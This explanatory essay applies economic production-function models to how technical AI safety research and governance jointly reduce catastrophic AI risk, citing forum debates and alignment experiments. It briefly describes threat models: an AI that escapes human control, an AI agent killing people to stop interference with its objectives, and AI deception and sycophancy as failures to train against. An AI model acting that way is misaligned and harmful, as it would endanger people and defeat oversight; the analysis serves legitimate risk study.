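# Weakest-link and complementary-input models of combining technical AI safety work with governance

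## How two kinds of work can combine to reduce one risk

People who try to lower the risk of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence mostly work on either technical AI safety or governance. Technical safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as intended and for tests that show whether they do. Governance includes laws, international agreements and company rules, along with their enforcement, and some of these rules slow AI development down. Both kinds of work aim to reduce the same risk, so the value of another year of research may depend on how much governance there already is, and the value of more governance may depend on how much research has been done. Economists have long studied similar questions, usually about firms that combine labour with machines, and their tools can be applied to AI risk with some care.

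Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2020) considers developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race and therefore have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. In that setting, Dafoe wrote, safety work and work on managing the competition are sometimes substitutes, because progress on either one lowers the burden on the other. They are also sometimes complements. A better understanding of the dangers of competition could help safety researchers choose what to work on, and technical advances in verification (ways of checking what a rival is doing) could make global coordination easier. Dafoe concluded that people must work on all the promising strands. That advice fits complements better than substitutes, because if one kind of work can replace the other, it may be better to do only the one that takes fewer resources.

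Suppose R is the amount of research, in the technical sense above, G is the amount of governance, and Y is the output, the reduction in risk. A production function gives Y for each combination of R and G. The marginal value of research is the extra Y from a little more R with G held fixed, or the partial derivative ∂Y/∂R. The cross-partial derivative, ∂²Y/∂R∂G, is the rate at which this marginal value changes as G grows. Research and governance are complements where it is positive, because more governance then makes further research more valuable, and substitutes where it is negative, because more governance then makes further research less valuable. For any smooth function, the order of the two derivatives doesn't matter, so if governance raises the marginal value of research, research raises the marginal value of governance at the same rate.

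Neither input has natural units. R might be measured in researcher-years, and G perhaps by the share of large AI training runs that an inspector can visit. Any numbers given for R and G are only illustrations.

### The CES family

Economists often use a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = (aR^ρ + (1 − a)G^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on research, and ρ (rho), which is at most 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. If governance falls slightly, research has to rise by a certain amount per unit of governance lost to keep output constant. This exchange rate is the marginal value of governance divided by that of research, which equals ((1 − a)/a) × (R/G)^(1 − ρ). At ρ = 1 the exponent is zero, so the rate is the same whatever the mix of inputs. At lower values of ρ, governance gets harder to replace as it gets scarcer.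 The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in R/G that goes with a one per cent change in the exchange rate. For the CES function it equals 1/(1 − ρ) at every point, which is why the function is named for its constant elasticity of substitution.

Three well-known forms are cases of this formula. At ρ = 1 it becomes the additive form, Y = aR + (1 − a)G, with infinite elasticity. As ρ approaches 0 it becomes the multiplicative or Cobb-Douglas form, Y = R^a × G^(1 − a), with an elasticity of one. As ρ falls towards minus infinity the weights drop out and what remains is the weakest-link or Leontief form, Y = min(R, G), with an elasticity of zero. (With other units the last would be min(R/c, G/d), where c and d are the amounts of each input that one unit of output requires.)

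In this example, R = 4, G = 1 and the weights are equal, so research is plentiful and governance is scarce. The table shows the output, and how much one more unit of either input would add to it, for the three forms and for two values of ρ between them.

| Form | ρ | Elasticity | Output | Gain from one more R | Gain from one more G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | infinite | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
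| Between | 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Multiplicative | → 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Between | −1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| Weakest-link | → −∞ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the multiplicative row, for instance, output is √(4 × 1) = 2. A fifth unit of research raises it to √5, or 2.24, while a second unit of governance raises it to √8, or 2.83. Funders who agree on how much research and governance the world has could still value these two grants differently. A funder who believes in the additive form has no reason to prefer either grant. One who believes in the multiplicative form should think the governance grant is about three and a half times as good, and one who believes in the weakest link should think the research grant adds nothing until governance catches up.

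Asking what research would achieve with no governance is a quick way to find out which form someone has in mind. If ρ is above zero, research alone still achieves something. Four units of it give an output of 2 in the additive form and 1 at ρ = 0.5. If ρ is zero or below, the output is zero. Probably few people believe that safety research in an unregulated industry is completely useless, which counts against the multiplicative and weakest-link forms as literal descriptions of every mix of research and governance. These forms may still describe mixes close to the present one well enough, and the multiplicative form also gives a simple rule for dividing a budget.

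The cross-partial of the CES function is (1 − ρ) times the product of the two marginal values, divided by Y. It is zero in the additive form and positive for every finite ρ below 1. In the multiplicative form with equal weights, it equals 1/(4√(RG)), or 0.125 at R = 4 and G = 1. The weakest-link form has a corner at R = G, where the cross-partial does not exist, and on either side of the corner the cross-partial is zero. The inputs are still complements, because starting from R = G = 1, an extra unit of research or governance alone adds nothing, while an extra unit of both adds one unit of output.

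### When each input either succeeds or fails

Amounts such as 4 and 1 are hard to match to anything real, and arguments about AI risk more often use probabilities. Suppose research succeeds with probability r and governance succeeds with probability g, independently. If avoiding a catastrophe takes both, the chance of avoiding it is rg. A safety test that companies must pass needs both, because someone has to invent a test that works and someone has to make the companies run it. If either success is enough, a catastrophe happens only when both fail, which has probability (1 − r)(1 − g), so the chance of avoiding it is r + g − rg.

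Suppose research succeeds with probability r = 0.6 and governance with probability g = 0.3. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.18 if both must succeed and 0.72 if either suffices. Raising r to 0.7 adds 0.03 to that chance if both must succeed, because the improvement in research matters only in the 30 per cent of cases where governance succeeds. It adds 0.07 if either suffices, because the improvement then matters only in the 70 per cent of cases where governance fails. In general, the marginal value of r is g when both must succeed and 1 − g when either suffices, so the cross-partials are +1 and −1 respectively.

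The difference in sign has a practical side. Imagine that an election goes badly and g drops from 0.3 to 0.1. Under the both-needed formula the same research improvement is now worth 0.01 where it had been worth 0.03. Under the either-suffices formula its worth has risen from 0.07 to 0.09. So "politics is hopeless, therefore fund research" is a sound argument under one formula and a bad one under the other, and those who make it seldom say which they assume. The formulas also differ on where an equal improvement does most. Raising g by 0.1 from the original position adds 0.06 when it takes both, which beats research, and 0.04 when either suffices, which does not. (Whether ten points of g cost the same as ten points of r is another matter.)

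Most real views lie somewhere between these formulas. A person might think that the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither effort succeeds, 60 per cent if only research does, 40 per cent if only governance does and 95 per cent if both do. The cross-partial is the chance with both plus the chance with neither, minus the two chances with only one, which gives 0.95 + 0.10 − 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.05. The two efforts therefore barely interact, although the person who gave those numbers would very likely say that "we need both".

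Independence is also a strong assumption. Both efforts might depend mainly on how many years remain before dangerous systems arrive, so that research succeeds whenever governance does. The chance that both succeed is then the smaller of the two chances, 0.3, and raising r to 0.7 does not change it. This is the weakest-link form again, but here it results from a shared cause rather than from ρ. If instead the two never succeed in the same scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is r + g, or 0.9, which is the additive form.

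### Replacing an input and raising its value

Economists use "substitute" in two senses that are easily confused. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily more governance can make up for less research while output stays constant. The cross-partial measures how the marginal value of research changes when governance grows and research stays fixed. Governance can readily replace research (a high elasticity) even when more governance raises the marginal value of research (a positive cross-partial).

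In the multiplicative form, governance can replace research and also make additional research more valuable. With R = 4 and G = 1, the output is 2. If governance doubles, R = 2 is enough for the same output, so governance has replaced half of the research. But if research stays at 4, a fifth unit of it adds 0.33 when G = 2, against 0.24 when G = 1. Dafoe's remark that progress on competition lowers the burden on safety work, read literally, is about replacement at a constant level of safety. It holds even for inputs that are complements by the cross-partial, so his two "sometimes" can both be true of the same situation.

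Returns to scale can make the elasticity of substitution and the cross-partial disagree. If the whole CES expression is raised to a power ν (nu), doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2^ν. The elasticity doesn't change, because the lines of constant output stay where they were, but the cross-partial now takes the sign of ν − ρ. In the additive form, research and governance replace each other one for one without limit, so the elasticity is infinite whatever the value of ν. With ν = ½, which gives sharply diminishing returns, a fifth unit of research adds 0.151 when G = 1 and 0.139 when G = 2, so the cross-partial classes the inputs as substitutes. With ν = 2, the same unit adds 2.75 when G = 1 and 3.25 when G = 2, so it classes them as complements.

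*System Reliability and Free Riding*, a paper on computer security by the economist Hal Varian, separates these layers. An inner function F combines the efforts of two people, and an outer function P turns the combined effort into the probability that a system works. If F is the plain sum of the efforts, the cross-partial is the second derivative of P. Varian assumed that each further bit of effort raises the probability by less than the last, at least in the region that matters, which makes summed efforts substitutes. This assumption may not hold in AI safety. If small efforts achieve almost nothing until the total passes some threshold, P is S-shaped, and summed efforts are complements on the lower part of the curve and substitutes on the upper part.

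### Probability, log probability and hazard

The outer layer matters even when analysts agree on the facts, because they measure safety on different scales. In the both-needed formula, the chance of success is rg, which has a cross-partial of +1, but its logarithm, log r + log g, has a cross-partial of zero. Raising r from 0.6 to 0.7 multiplies the chance of success by 7/6 for any g. An analyst who plots log probabilities will therefore find no interaction between r and g, even though they are complements in probability.

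Models in which risk builds up over time often use a third scale, cumulative hazard. The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, and the cumulative hazard H is its sum over time. The probability of a catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of one per cent a month for two years gives H = 0.24 and a probability of about 21 per cent. The chance of getting through safely is e^(−H), so H is the logarithm of that chance with the sign reversed. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI by rule or agreement, is a kind of governance that acts on H directly. It can lower the hazard in each month, though it may also add months over which the hazard accumulates.

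Suppose that research and pacing would each halve the hazard H. Starting from H = 3, the first halving lowers H by 1.5 and the second by only 0.75, so the inputs are substitutes on the hazard scale. But the chance of getting through safely rises from 5 per cent to 22 and then to 47, a gain of 17 percentage points followed by one of 25, so they are complements on the probability scale. Starting from H = 1, the chance rises from 37 per cent to 61 and then to 78, a gain of 24 points followed by one of 17, so the inputs are substitutes on both scales. For small changes, the turning point is at H = 1, where the probability of catastrophe is about 63 per cent. When catastrophe is nearly certain, a single halving still leaves it very likely and the second raises the chance of safety by more, whereas when the risk is already moderate, each halving leaves less for the other to remove.

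Two people who share every assumption about how research and pacing work, and differ only in how dangerous they think AI is, can therefore disagree about the sign of the cross-partial without either making a mistake.

| How the inputs work | Cross-partial in the chance of avoiding catastrophe | Cross-partial in the log of that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding catastrophe takes both | positive | zero |
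| Either one suffices | negative | negative |
| Each removes a separate part of H | positive | zero |
| Each cuts H by a fraction | positive if H is above 1, negative if below | negative |

Someone deciding how much to spend should normally measure risk as a probability. A fall in risk from 21 per cent to 20 saves as many lives in expectation as a fall from 2 per cent to 1, although the second fall is much larger on a logarithmic scale. Every scale that rises with safety ranks outcomes in the same order, so any of them can be used to judge which of two equally expensive grants does more good. But whether "each dollar for governance makes research more valuable" is true can depend on the scale, and such claims matter when deciding how much money the field should receive.

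### Weakest inputs and weakest contributors

"Weakest link" has another meaning, which writers on AI also use, from the economic theory of public goods. These are benefits that people can enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for them. Economists had usually taken the amount of a public good to be the sum of individual contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Jack Hirshleifer (1983) considered two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets the smallest individual contribution, and under the best-shot rule it gets the largest. In his main example, as retold in Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, each inhabitant of a low-lying island called Anarchia builds a dyke against the sea. Water that tops the lowest dyke floods the whole island, so the height of that dyke determines how well everyone is protected.

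The function min(R, G) has the same form as the weakest-link production function, X = min(x₁, x₂, …), but its inputs are different. On Anarchia, each x is the amount of dyke contributed by a different person, who has their own budget and preferences. R and G are amounts of two different things, and a single funder could buy both.

Hirshleifer studied how much people choose to contribute to a public good when each spends their own money. He found that their tendency to provide too little is much milder under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are simply added together, and worse under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, an islander gains nothing by building a higher wall than the neighbours, but can't rely on a neighbour's higher wall either. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with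 players who moved in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the theory. These findings don't tell a single funder how to treat scarce governance, because research and governance are inputs, not contributors who could free-ride on each other. The findings become relevant when several funders each pay for a different input and have to coordinate.

Protection can also be weak when incentive problems are mild. Varian modeled a group whose members value a system's reliability equally but find effort burdensome to different degrees. Under the weakest-link rule, the member who finds effort most burdensome sets the level for everybody. That member's burden tends to be greater in a larger group, so reliability falls as the group grows. Under the sum rule, the member who finds effort least burdensome does all the work, and reliability rises as the group grows.

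Brooks objects to the island example because an islander can build a dyke round all of their own land, including the inland side. On a square island split equally between two people, this takes three side-lengths of dyke instead of the two needed for the coast alone, but the builder's safety no longer depends on the lowest dyke on the island. Whether a country can protect itself from AI independently of its neighbours probably depends on the harm. It can strengthen its own power grid against AI-assisted attacks whatever its neighbours do. It is hard to think of a comparable defence against an AI system that has escaped human control and can act anywhere.

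Writers on AI have mostly applied these categories to countries. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) treat basic safety capabilities and monitoring as a weakest-link good, because unsafe development in any one jurisdiction could endanger all the others. They treat breakthroughs in technical methods, such as formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification), as best-shot goods, because many can use a breakthrough once somebody has made it. They put shared standards for safety assessment under the sum rule, but warn that developers may move to places with lighter rules. That warning suggests that standards are closer to a weakest-link good, since developers who can move freely need only meet the standards of the laxest country.

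AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, had earlier divided the problem in a similar way, for a scenario where governments lead development. It classed technical safety, taken in isolation, as a "single best effort" good, like deflecting an asteroid, and thought governments would probably make a substantial attempt at it if they were not racing. It classed the promise not to seize the benefits of advanced AI for one country as "mutual restraint", which is much harder to secure.

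This conclusion about best-shot goods is more hopeful than Hirshleifer's, but the two are compatible. One large country may have so much to lose that it pays for the entire effort alone, and still spend less than would be best for the world, because it counts only its own losses.

How countries' efforts combine within research or governance doesn't determine how research and governance combine with each other. Suppose three countries do 4, 1 and 1 units of research and publish the results, so everyone benefits from the best effort and R = 4. Their enforcement of AI rules is 5, 3 and 1, and developers can move to the laxest country, so G = 1. These are the values of R and G in the CES table, and any of its rows could still be right. Another unit of enforcement in the strictest country adds nothing under any row. Another unit in the laxest country adds 0.5 if research and governance add up,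 0.83 if they multiply, and 1 if the scarcer input sets the limit.

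## Models in which the inputs multiply

*When causes multiply*, a 2018 forum post by Denise Melchin, argues that many causes interact in more complicated ways than simple addition, and that the Cobb-Douglas function may describe some of them better. Effective altruists usually compare causes as if their benefits added up. Melchin imagines a world that is poor both economically and culturally. If everyone worked only on the economy, the result could be a dystopia like *Brave New World*, and if everyone worked only on culture, people would have beautiful art and good friendships but still starve. In an example closer to AI safety, she suggests that technical ideas for improving institutions' decisions, such as better forecasting, may multiply with the institutions' willingness to use them.

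### Splitting a budget by output elasticity

Melchin's function allows any two exponents, whereas those in the CES version have to add up to one. With research and governance as the inputs, it is

Y = K × R^α × G^β

where K stands for everything else that affects the output. The exponent α is the output elasticity of research, the percentage by which Y rises when R rises by one per cent, and β is the same for governance. These are different from the elasticity of substitution.

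Suppose a unit of research costs p dollars and a unit of governance costs q. The marginal value of research is αY/R and a dollar buys 1/p units, so an extra dollar for research adds αY/(pR) to the output. An extra dollar for governance adds βY/(qG). As long as one of these is larger, moving a dollar towards it raises the output, so at the best split they are equal. Cancelling Y and rearranging gives

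pR / qG = α / β

The left side is research spending divided by governance spending. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, a funder with $90 million should spend $60 million on research and $30 million on governance. In Melchin's example, labour has an elasticity of 1 and capital 0.1, so labour should get ten times as much money as capital. She was extending an earlier essay by Sam Bankman-Fried, which looked at causes that multiply with equal elasticities, where the best split is equal.

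Only the multiplicative form has the property that the prices p and q do not affect how the money is divided. The table shows the best use of $90 million when a unit of research costs $1 million and the price of a unit of governance doubles. In the additive row, a unit of governance does as much good as 1.5 units of research. In the multiplicative row, the elasticities are equal. In the weakest-link row, each unit of output takes one unit of both inputs.

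| Form | Governance costs $1m a unit | Governance costs $2m a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | all on governance | all on research |
| Multiplicative | $45m on each | $45m on each |
| Weakest-link | $45m on each | $30m on research, $60m on governance |

If the price of governance doubles, a funder under the multiplicative rule spends the same amount on it as before and gets half as much. Under the weakest-link rule, the funder has to keep the two inputs in fixed proportion, and so spends more on governance. Under the additive rule, the funder spends everything on the input that does more good per dollar, so the price change can move the whole budget from governance to technical work.

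An essential input can still deserve a small share of the budget. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, commented on Melchin's post that the willingness of national governments to adopt better methods seems much less elastic than the methods themselves. Suppose the outcome is proportional to that willingness, but doubling the money spent on persuading governments raises willingness by only 7 per cent. The output elasticity of that money is then about 0.1. If research has an elasticity of 1, persuasion should get a tenth as much money as research, even though research would achieve nothing if governments were completely unwilling.

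The split also depends less on complementarity than Melchin's contrast with additive causes suggests. Any split that maximises Y also maximises its logarithm, log K + α log R + β log G. A funder who thinks research and governance do separate good, with logarithmic returns to each, would therefore choose the same budget as one who thinks they multiply. With additive causes, a funder should put everything into one only if returns are constant or the budget is too small to equalise their marginal values.

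The rule splits money according to the elasticities alone. If every unit of research became 10⁴⁴ times as powerful, only the constant K would change, and the split would stay the same. Another commenter on the post missed this when discussing an argument, mentioned by Bankman-Fried, that one cause is 44 orders of magnitude more valuable than another. The commenter thought that if the causes multiplied, the rule would split the money 1 to 10⁴⁴, effectively ignoring the less valuable cause. The commenter also made a better point, that the highest estimates of a cause's value are the most likely to be too high, so funders should spread their money more evenly than either form implies.

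### What a small funder can change

Melchin had noted that effective altruists could hardly change the worldwide ratio of spending between two big causes, so the calculation would often just show them which single cause to fund, much as in an additive model. Shulman agreed. If donors cut the risk of existential catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9, he wrote, they might increase the benefits of donations to the Against Malaria Foundation by a fraction of a per cent, because civilisation would be more likely to survive long enough to receive them. (The chance of survival itself rises from 90 to 91 per cent, or by about 1.1 per cent.) That increase is too small to make much difference to how donors should divide their money between the two causes, even though Shulman thought the one-point cut could be worth tens of millions of lives in expectation among people alive now.

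He considered diminishing returns much more important, because the cost of each further percentage point is likely to grow many times over as the cheaper opportunities run out. Melchin agreed and said that perhaps she should have discussed particular interventions more and whole causes less. She still thought it useful to encourage people to think about such interactions, even when they don't change the decision.

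This reply is strong for existential risk and malaria, but weaker for research and governance within AI safety, where the totals are smaller. In the multiplicative form, if governance grows by some factor, the marginal value of research grows by that factor to the power β. With β = 0.5, adding 1 per cent to all governance makes research about 0.5 per cent more valuable at the margin, which is negligible, but adding 50 per cent makes it 22 per cent more valuable. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, a late 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated all AI safety spending at between $0.1 and $0.2 billion a year, so a single donor with another $100 million a year could have increased the total by at least half. Shulman accepted that multiplication is "a big deal" where a community has strong control over the key variables. A donor with $10,000 can take the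 totals as given, though the ratio of research to governance still affects which grant is better.

### Time multiplied by the square root of researchers

The LessWrong post also has a multiplicative model of its own, in which governance works by buying time. It concerns alignment research, the part of technical safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The total progress A that researchers make before someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is

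A = √N × ∫₀ᵀ f(t) dt

Here T is the time available, N is the number of trained researchers, and f(t) is how productive alignment work is at time t, given how capable AI is by then. If f(t) is always 1, this becomes A = T√N. The post calls the formula a "spherical cow approximation", after the physicists' joke about crude simplifications.

Doubling the time spent doubles progress, more or less by definition. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by only √2, or about 1.41, because some things take time however many people work on them. The post illustrates this with Warren Buffett's line that nine pregnant women can't produce a baby in one month, but adds that the limit is less strict in research, where doubling the number of inventive people sometimes doubles the chance of a new idea.

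Regulation or a pause that doubles T could also double N, because more people have time to train as researchers. Progress is then 2 × √2 = 2√2, or about 2.83, times as great. Funding alone, with T unchanged, would have to increase N eightfold to get the same result, because √8 = 2√2. The gain from a pause may be smaller if regulation slows AI most in the early years, because researchers then spend more of their time with only weak AI systems to study and to help them, which lowers the average of f.

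T and N are complements in this model because the marginal value of time is √N. An extra year adds 20 units of progress with 400 researchers and 28 with 800. Governance enters only through T and, indirectly, N. The model leaves out any rule that makes companies use what the researchers find, as well as the post's other route to survival, which is never to build superintelligence. That route wouldn't depend on alignment research, so governance strong enough to secure it would be a substitute for research. The writer thought this route would be very hard to achieve, because every country's leaders might have to believe that building superintelligence is riskier than abstaining. The writer also thought it shouldn't take up all of the community's efforts.

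### Eight times the funding or ten more years

The post's case for asking for money rests on a comparison of costs, although the formula seems to favour regulation. Eight times the upper estimate of $0.2 billion is $1.6 billion a year. The writer compared this with the United States military budget of $800 billion and did not consider it "an impossibly big ask". Doubling the time might mean delaying the leading AI companies by ten years, which might cost them $5,000 billion in expected value. The writer guessed that the US was spending about $300 billion a year on AI, including $235 billion by four large technology companies. Those companies were fighting regulation and winning, and both the US and China would have to give up the race. The writer thought that advocates could ask for both money and regulation.

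One of the two sums is a yearly budget and the other is a total. Over ten years, an eightfold budget adds $14 billion, about a 360th of $5,000 billion. Shareholders would bear the $5,000 billion loss, while a funder would pay only for the campaign for a delay, and the post doesn't estimate what that campaign would cost. A reply published with the post made a similar point, that funding and regulation draw on different pools of resources, so the choice is about where to put advocacy. On the post's figures, asking for the delay is the better use of an advocate's effort if it is more than about 360 times easier to get politicians to impose a dollar of losses on companies than to add a dollar to the research budget. That could be true, because legislators often impose costs on companies that they would never put in a budget, but it's hard to know.

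The spending figures are now out of date. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, July 2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that philanthropists could spend $37 to $100 billion a year across all causes. AI safety would get only part of this, but $1.6 billion is less than 5 per cent of the lower figure. With that much money available, the supply of capable researchers could well become a tighter limit than the budget.

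Melchin's rule, applied to T√N, gives two-thirds of the money to time and one-third to researchers, because the exponents are 1 and ½. But the rule assumes that each input has a constant price, and neither does here. Delay usually comes in large pieces. A campaign that leaves a bill one vote short of passing buys no delay, and the next few dollars may buy several years. The cost of researchers also depends on T, since they need salaries for as long as the work lasts. Suppose there is enough money for 4,000 researcher-years. Employing 400 people for ten years gives A = 10 × √400 = 200, while employing 200 people for twenty years gives 20 × √200 = 283. Doubling the period without adding researcher-years therefore raises A, but only by a factor of √2. The remaining factor of two in the 2√2 comes from funding four times as many researcher-years.

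### Where the exponents come from

The post makes clear that the square root is a guess. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a formal model of paced AI development, also assumes square-root returns, so that 20 times the computing power for safety research gives only about 2.74 times the learning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an exponent of ¾ on the number of researchers in a model of technological progress in general. The next table repeats the comparison for several exponents, with the budget starting at $0.2 billion.

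| Exponent on N | Progress if T and N both double | Funding needed for the same progress | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 4 times | $0.8bn |
| ¾ | 3.4 times | 5 times | $1.0bn |
| ½ | 2.8 times | 8 times | $1.6bn |
| ¼ | 2.4 times | 32 times | $6.4bn |

Even with an exponent of ¼, the budget is far below the post's estimate of the cost of a delay. The conclusion about costs is therefore not very sensitive to the exponent, provided that the exponent stays constant as the number of researchers grows to 32 times the present number.

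Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, rejects the assumption of a constant exponent. That assumption implies that progress can be as fast as anyone likes, given enough researchers. Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory. Engineers can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many join the team, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and then repeat the process. His model uses the weakest-link form within one of the inputs. Effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the tools and methods for dividing up the work and combining the results.

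Trammell was writing about technological progress and AI development, but the same limit could apply to alignment. If the field has 400 researchers and could make good use of at most 1,000 with its present tools, funding can multiply progress by at most √2.5, or about 1.6, so no budget could match the effect of doubling the time. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers and equipment has usually been the tighter limit, but he writes that the question "has barely been studied" for AI research.

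The LessWrong post links to an essay by So8res, another writer on the forum, whose title suggests that alignment researchers don't "stack". New people tend to follow their own paths, and adding them shortens the wait for a solution, but less than proportionally. The effect depends on how long the paths are. If every path takes exactly 30 years, more people don't help at all. If each path has the same chance of success every year, regardless of how long someone has followed it, doubling the number of people halves the expected wait, and N should have an exponent of one.

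The square root fits an intermediate case, where the yearly chance of success on a path rises in proportion to the time already spent on it. The chance that nobody has succeeded by time T is then e^(−cT²N), where c is a constant. Because T²N is the square of the post's formula, T√N, the chance of success depends only on the value of that formula. Doubling N squares the chance of failure, doubling T raises it to the fourth power, and doubling both raises it to the eighth.

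| Chance of success at the start | With N doubled | With T doubled | With both doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 59% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.6% |

In the first row, doubling time and researchers separately produces gains of 16 and 39 percentage points, 55 in total, while doubling both together produces a gain of 63, so the two inputs are complements. In the second row, the separate gains total 69 points but doubling both adds only 50, so the inputs are substitutes. Someone who thinks alignment will probably succeed anyway can therefore accept A = T√N and still conclude that a pause makes extra researchers less valuable.

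### Cheaper researchers and stronger AI

It isn't clear whom to count in N. *PSA*, a 2026 forum post, argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. It lists only a few small groups because it leaves out most work on current models, while one commenter estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. The size of N cancels out of the comparison between funding and delay, which depends only on how much T and N grow. But the cost of increasing N matters a great deal, and it may be falling quickly.

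Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers in the study received $150. On all seven failures for which humans had proposed methods, the AI's best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, because the humans had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, if AI systems can do a large part of the work at this price, an eightfold increase in N requires much less than an eightfold increase in budget.

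However, copies of one AI system may add less than the same number of different people. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of its model Claude working on how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do, at a cost of about $22 an hour including training. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in seven days. Without different starting points, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Chen and colleagues saw similar convergence, as 98 per cent of the methods against sycophancy used the same basic technique, but teams in their study that explored more widely did no better. Neither experiment measured how progress grows with the number of AI researchers, so neither gives an exponent.

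The formula also counts all progress as useful for the systems that matter, which are stronger than any that researchers can study now. When Anthropic tried the best method from its nine copies on Claude Sonnet 4, using the training set-up for its own products, it found no statistically significant improvement, though it tested only one idea, with a simple way of scoring. Later results were better. The methods found by Chen and colleagues still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the AI researchers had used. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 until it scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, against 72 per cent for the released model. But the failures studied were narrow and easy to measure, and Anthropic did not check whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

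Whether such work carries over to superintelligence is disputed. Some commenters on *PSA* suspected that what works on current systems reveals little about much stronger ones. The commenter who had counted a few hundred researchers thought dismissing incremental work would be a huge mistake. If a constant fraction of progress carries over, A is multiplied by that fraction and the comparison between time and researchers doesn't change. If work done later, on systems closer to the dangerous ones, carries over better, then a year of delay near the end is worth more than a year of delay now, and more than the formula gives.

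Chen and colleagues give another reason to value time. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test took about 30 minutes on one processor. Harder failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, which would make each experiment much slower. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than AI capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. More researchers could run more of these long experiments in parallel, but they couldn't make each one finish sooner.

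## Safeguards that can each prevent a catastrophe alone

Nuclear engineers practise defence in depth. They make normal operation as reliable as they can, watch for faults anyway, and prepare for an emergency in case both of these fail. A serious accident then requires several failures at once, often pictured as the holes lining up in a stack of Swiss cheese slices. If research and governance are two such slices, the "either suffices" formula applies and they are substitutes, whereas in the multiplicative form either is worthless without the other.

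Defence in depth has become standard advice for AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggested using several independent, overlapping layers of safeguards, including some outside the AI model, such as controls on training data. By November, according to an update of the report, developers were combining safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release.

### Three layers against extinction

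Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers that a threat must get through before it kills everyone. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe to rebuild. If terrorists release an engineered virus, prevention has failed, but quarantine may still contain the outbreak. If that fails too, people in isolated places may survive. The probability of extinction from a given threat is

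p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the threat causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. (This g has nothing to do with the g for governance used earlier.) With c = 0.1, g = 0.2 and e = 0.05, the risk is one in a thousand. The second and third probabilities are conditional, because g covers only cases where prevention has failed and e only cases where response has failed as well. The formula therefore holds whether or not the layers are independent.

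Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise funders to ask which of the three probabilities they can halve most often. Halving any of them halves p, whereas lowering c by 0.1 lowers p by 0.1 × g × e, which depends on the other layers. A probability close to 1 may be very hard to halve. For example, a catastrophe caused by a large asteroid would very probably be global whatever anyone did. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food production, and none on trying to contain the damage.

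They also conclude that a large enough budget should cover every layer that has a decent chance of stopping the threat, because returns within each layer diminish. Once funders have used up the cheap opportunities in one layer, another becomes equally good value. A small budget may run out before that point.

### Research and governance as two layers

These layers are stages of a disaster, and both research and governance can contribute to each. A better training method might prevent an AI catastrophe, and so might a law against building the system. One of the paper's examples is an AI agent that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives. In the paper's scheme, such a threat grows in a few large steps, which leaves few chances to respond, and a deliberate attacker can anticipate the survivors' plans, so most of the protection would have to come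 from prevention.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) uses layers closer to research and governance. Humanity survives if scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, if countries ban the research, if powerful systems have goals that leave people alone, or if people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The ban is governance, and the last two depend mostly on research. If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. The risk is 66 per cent if each chance is 10 per cent, and one in 10,000 if each is 90 per cent. The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that people might survive in some way that isn't on the list, so the calculated risk is only an upper bound. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this in principle but doubted that their method overestimates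 the risk by much.

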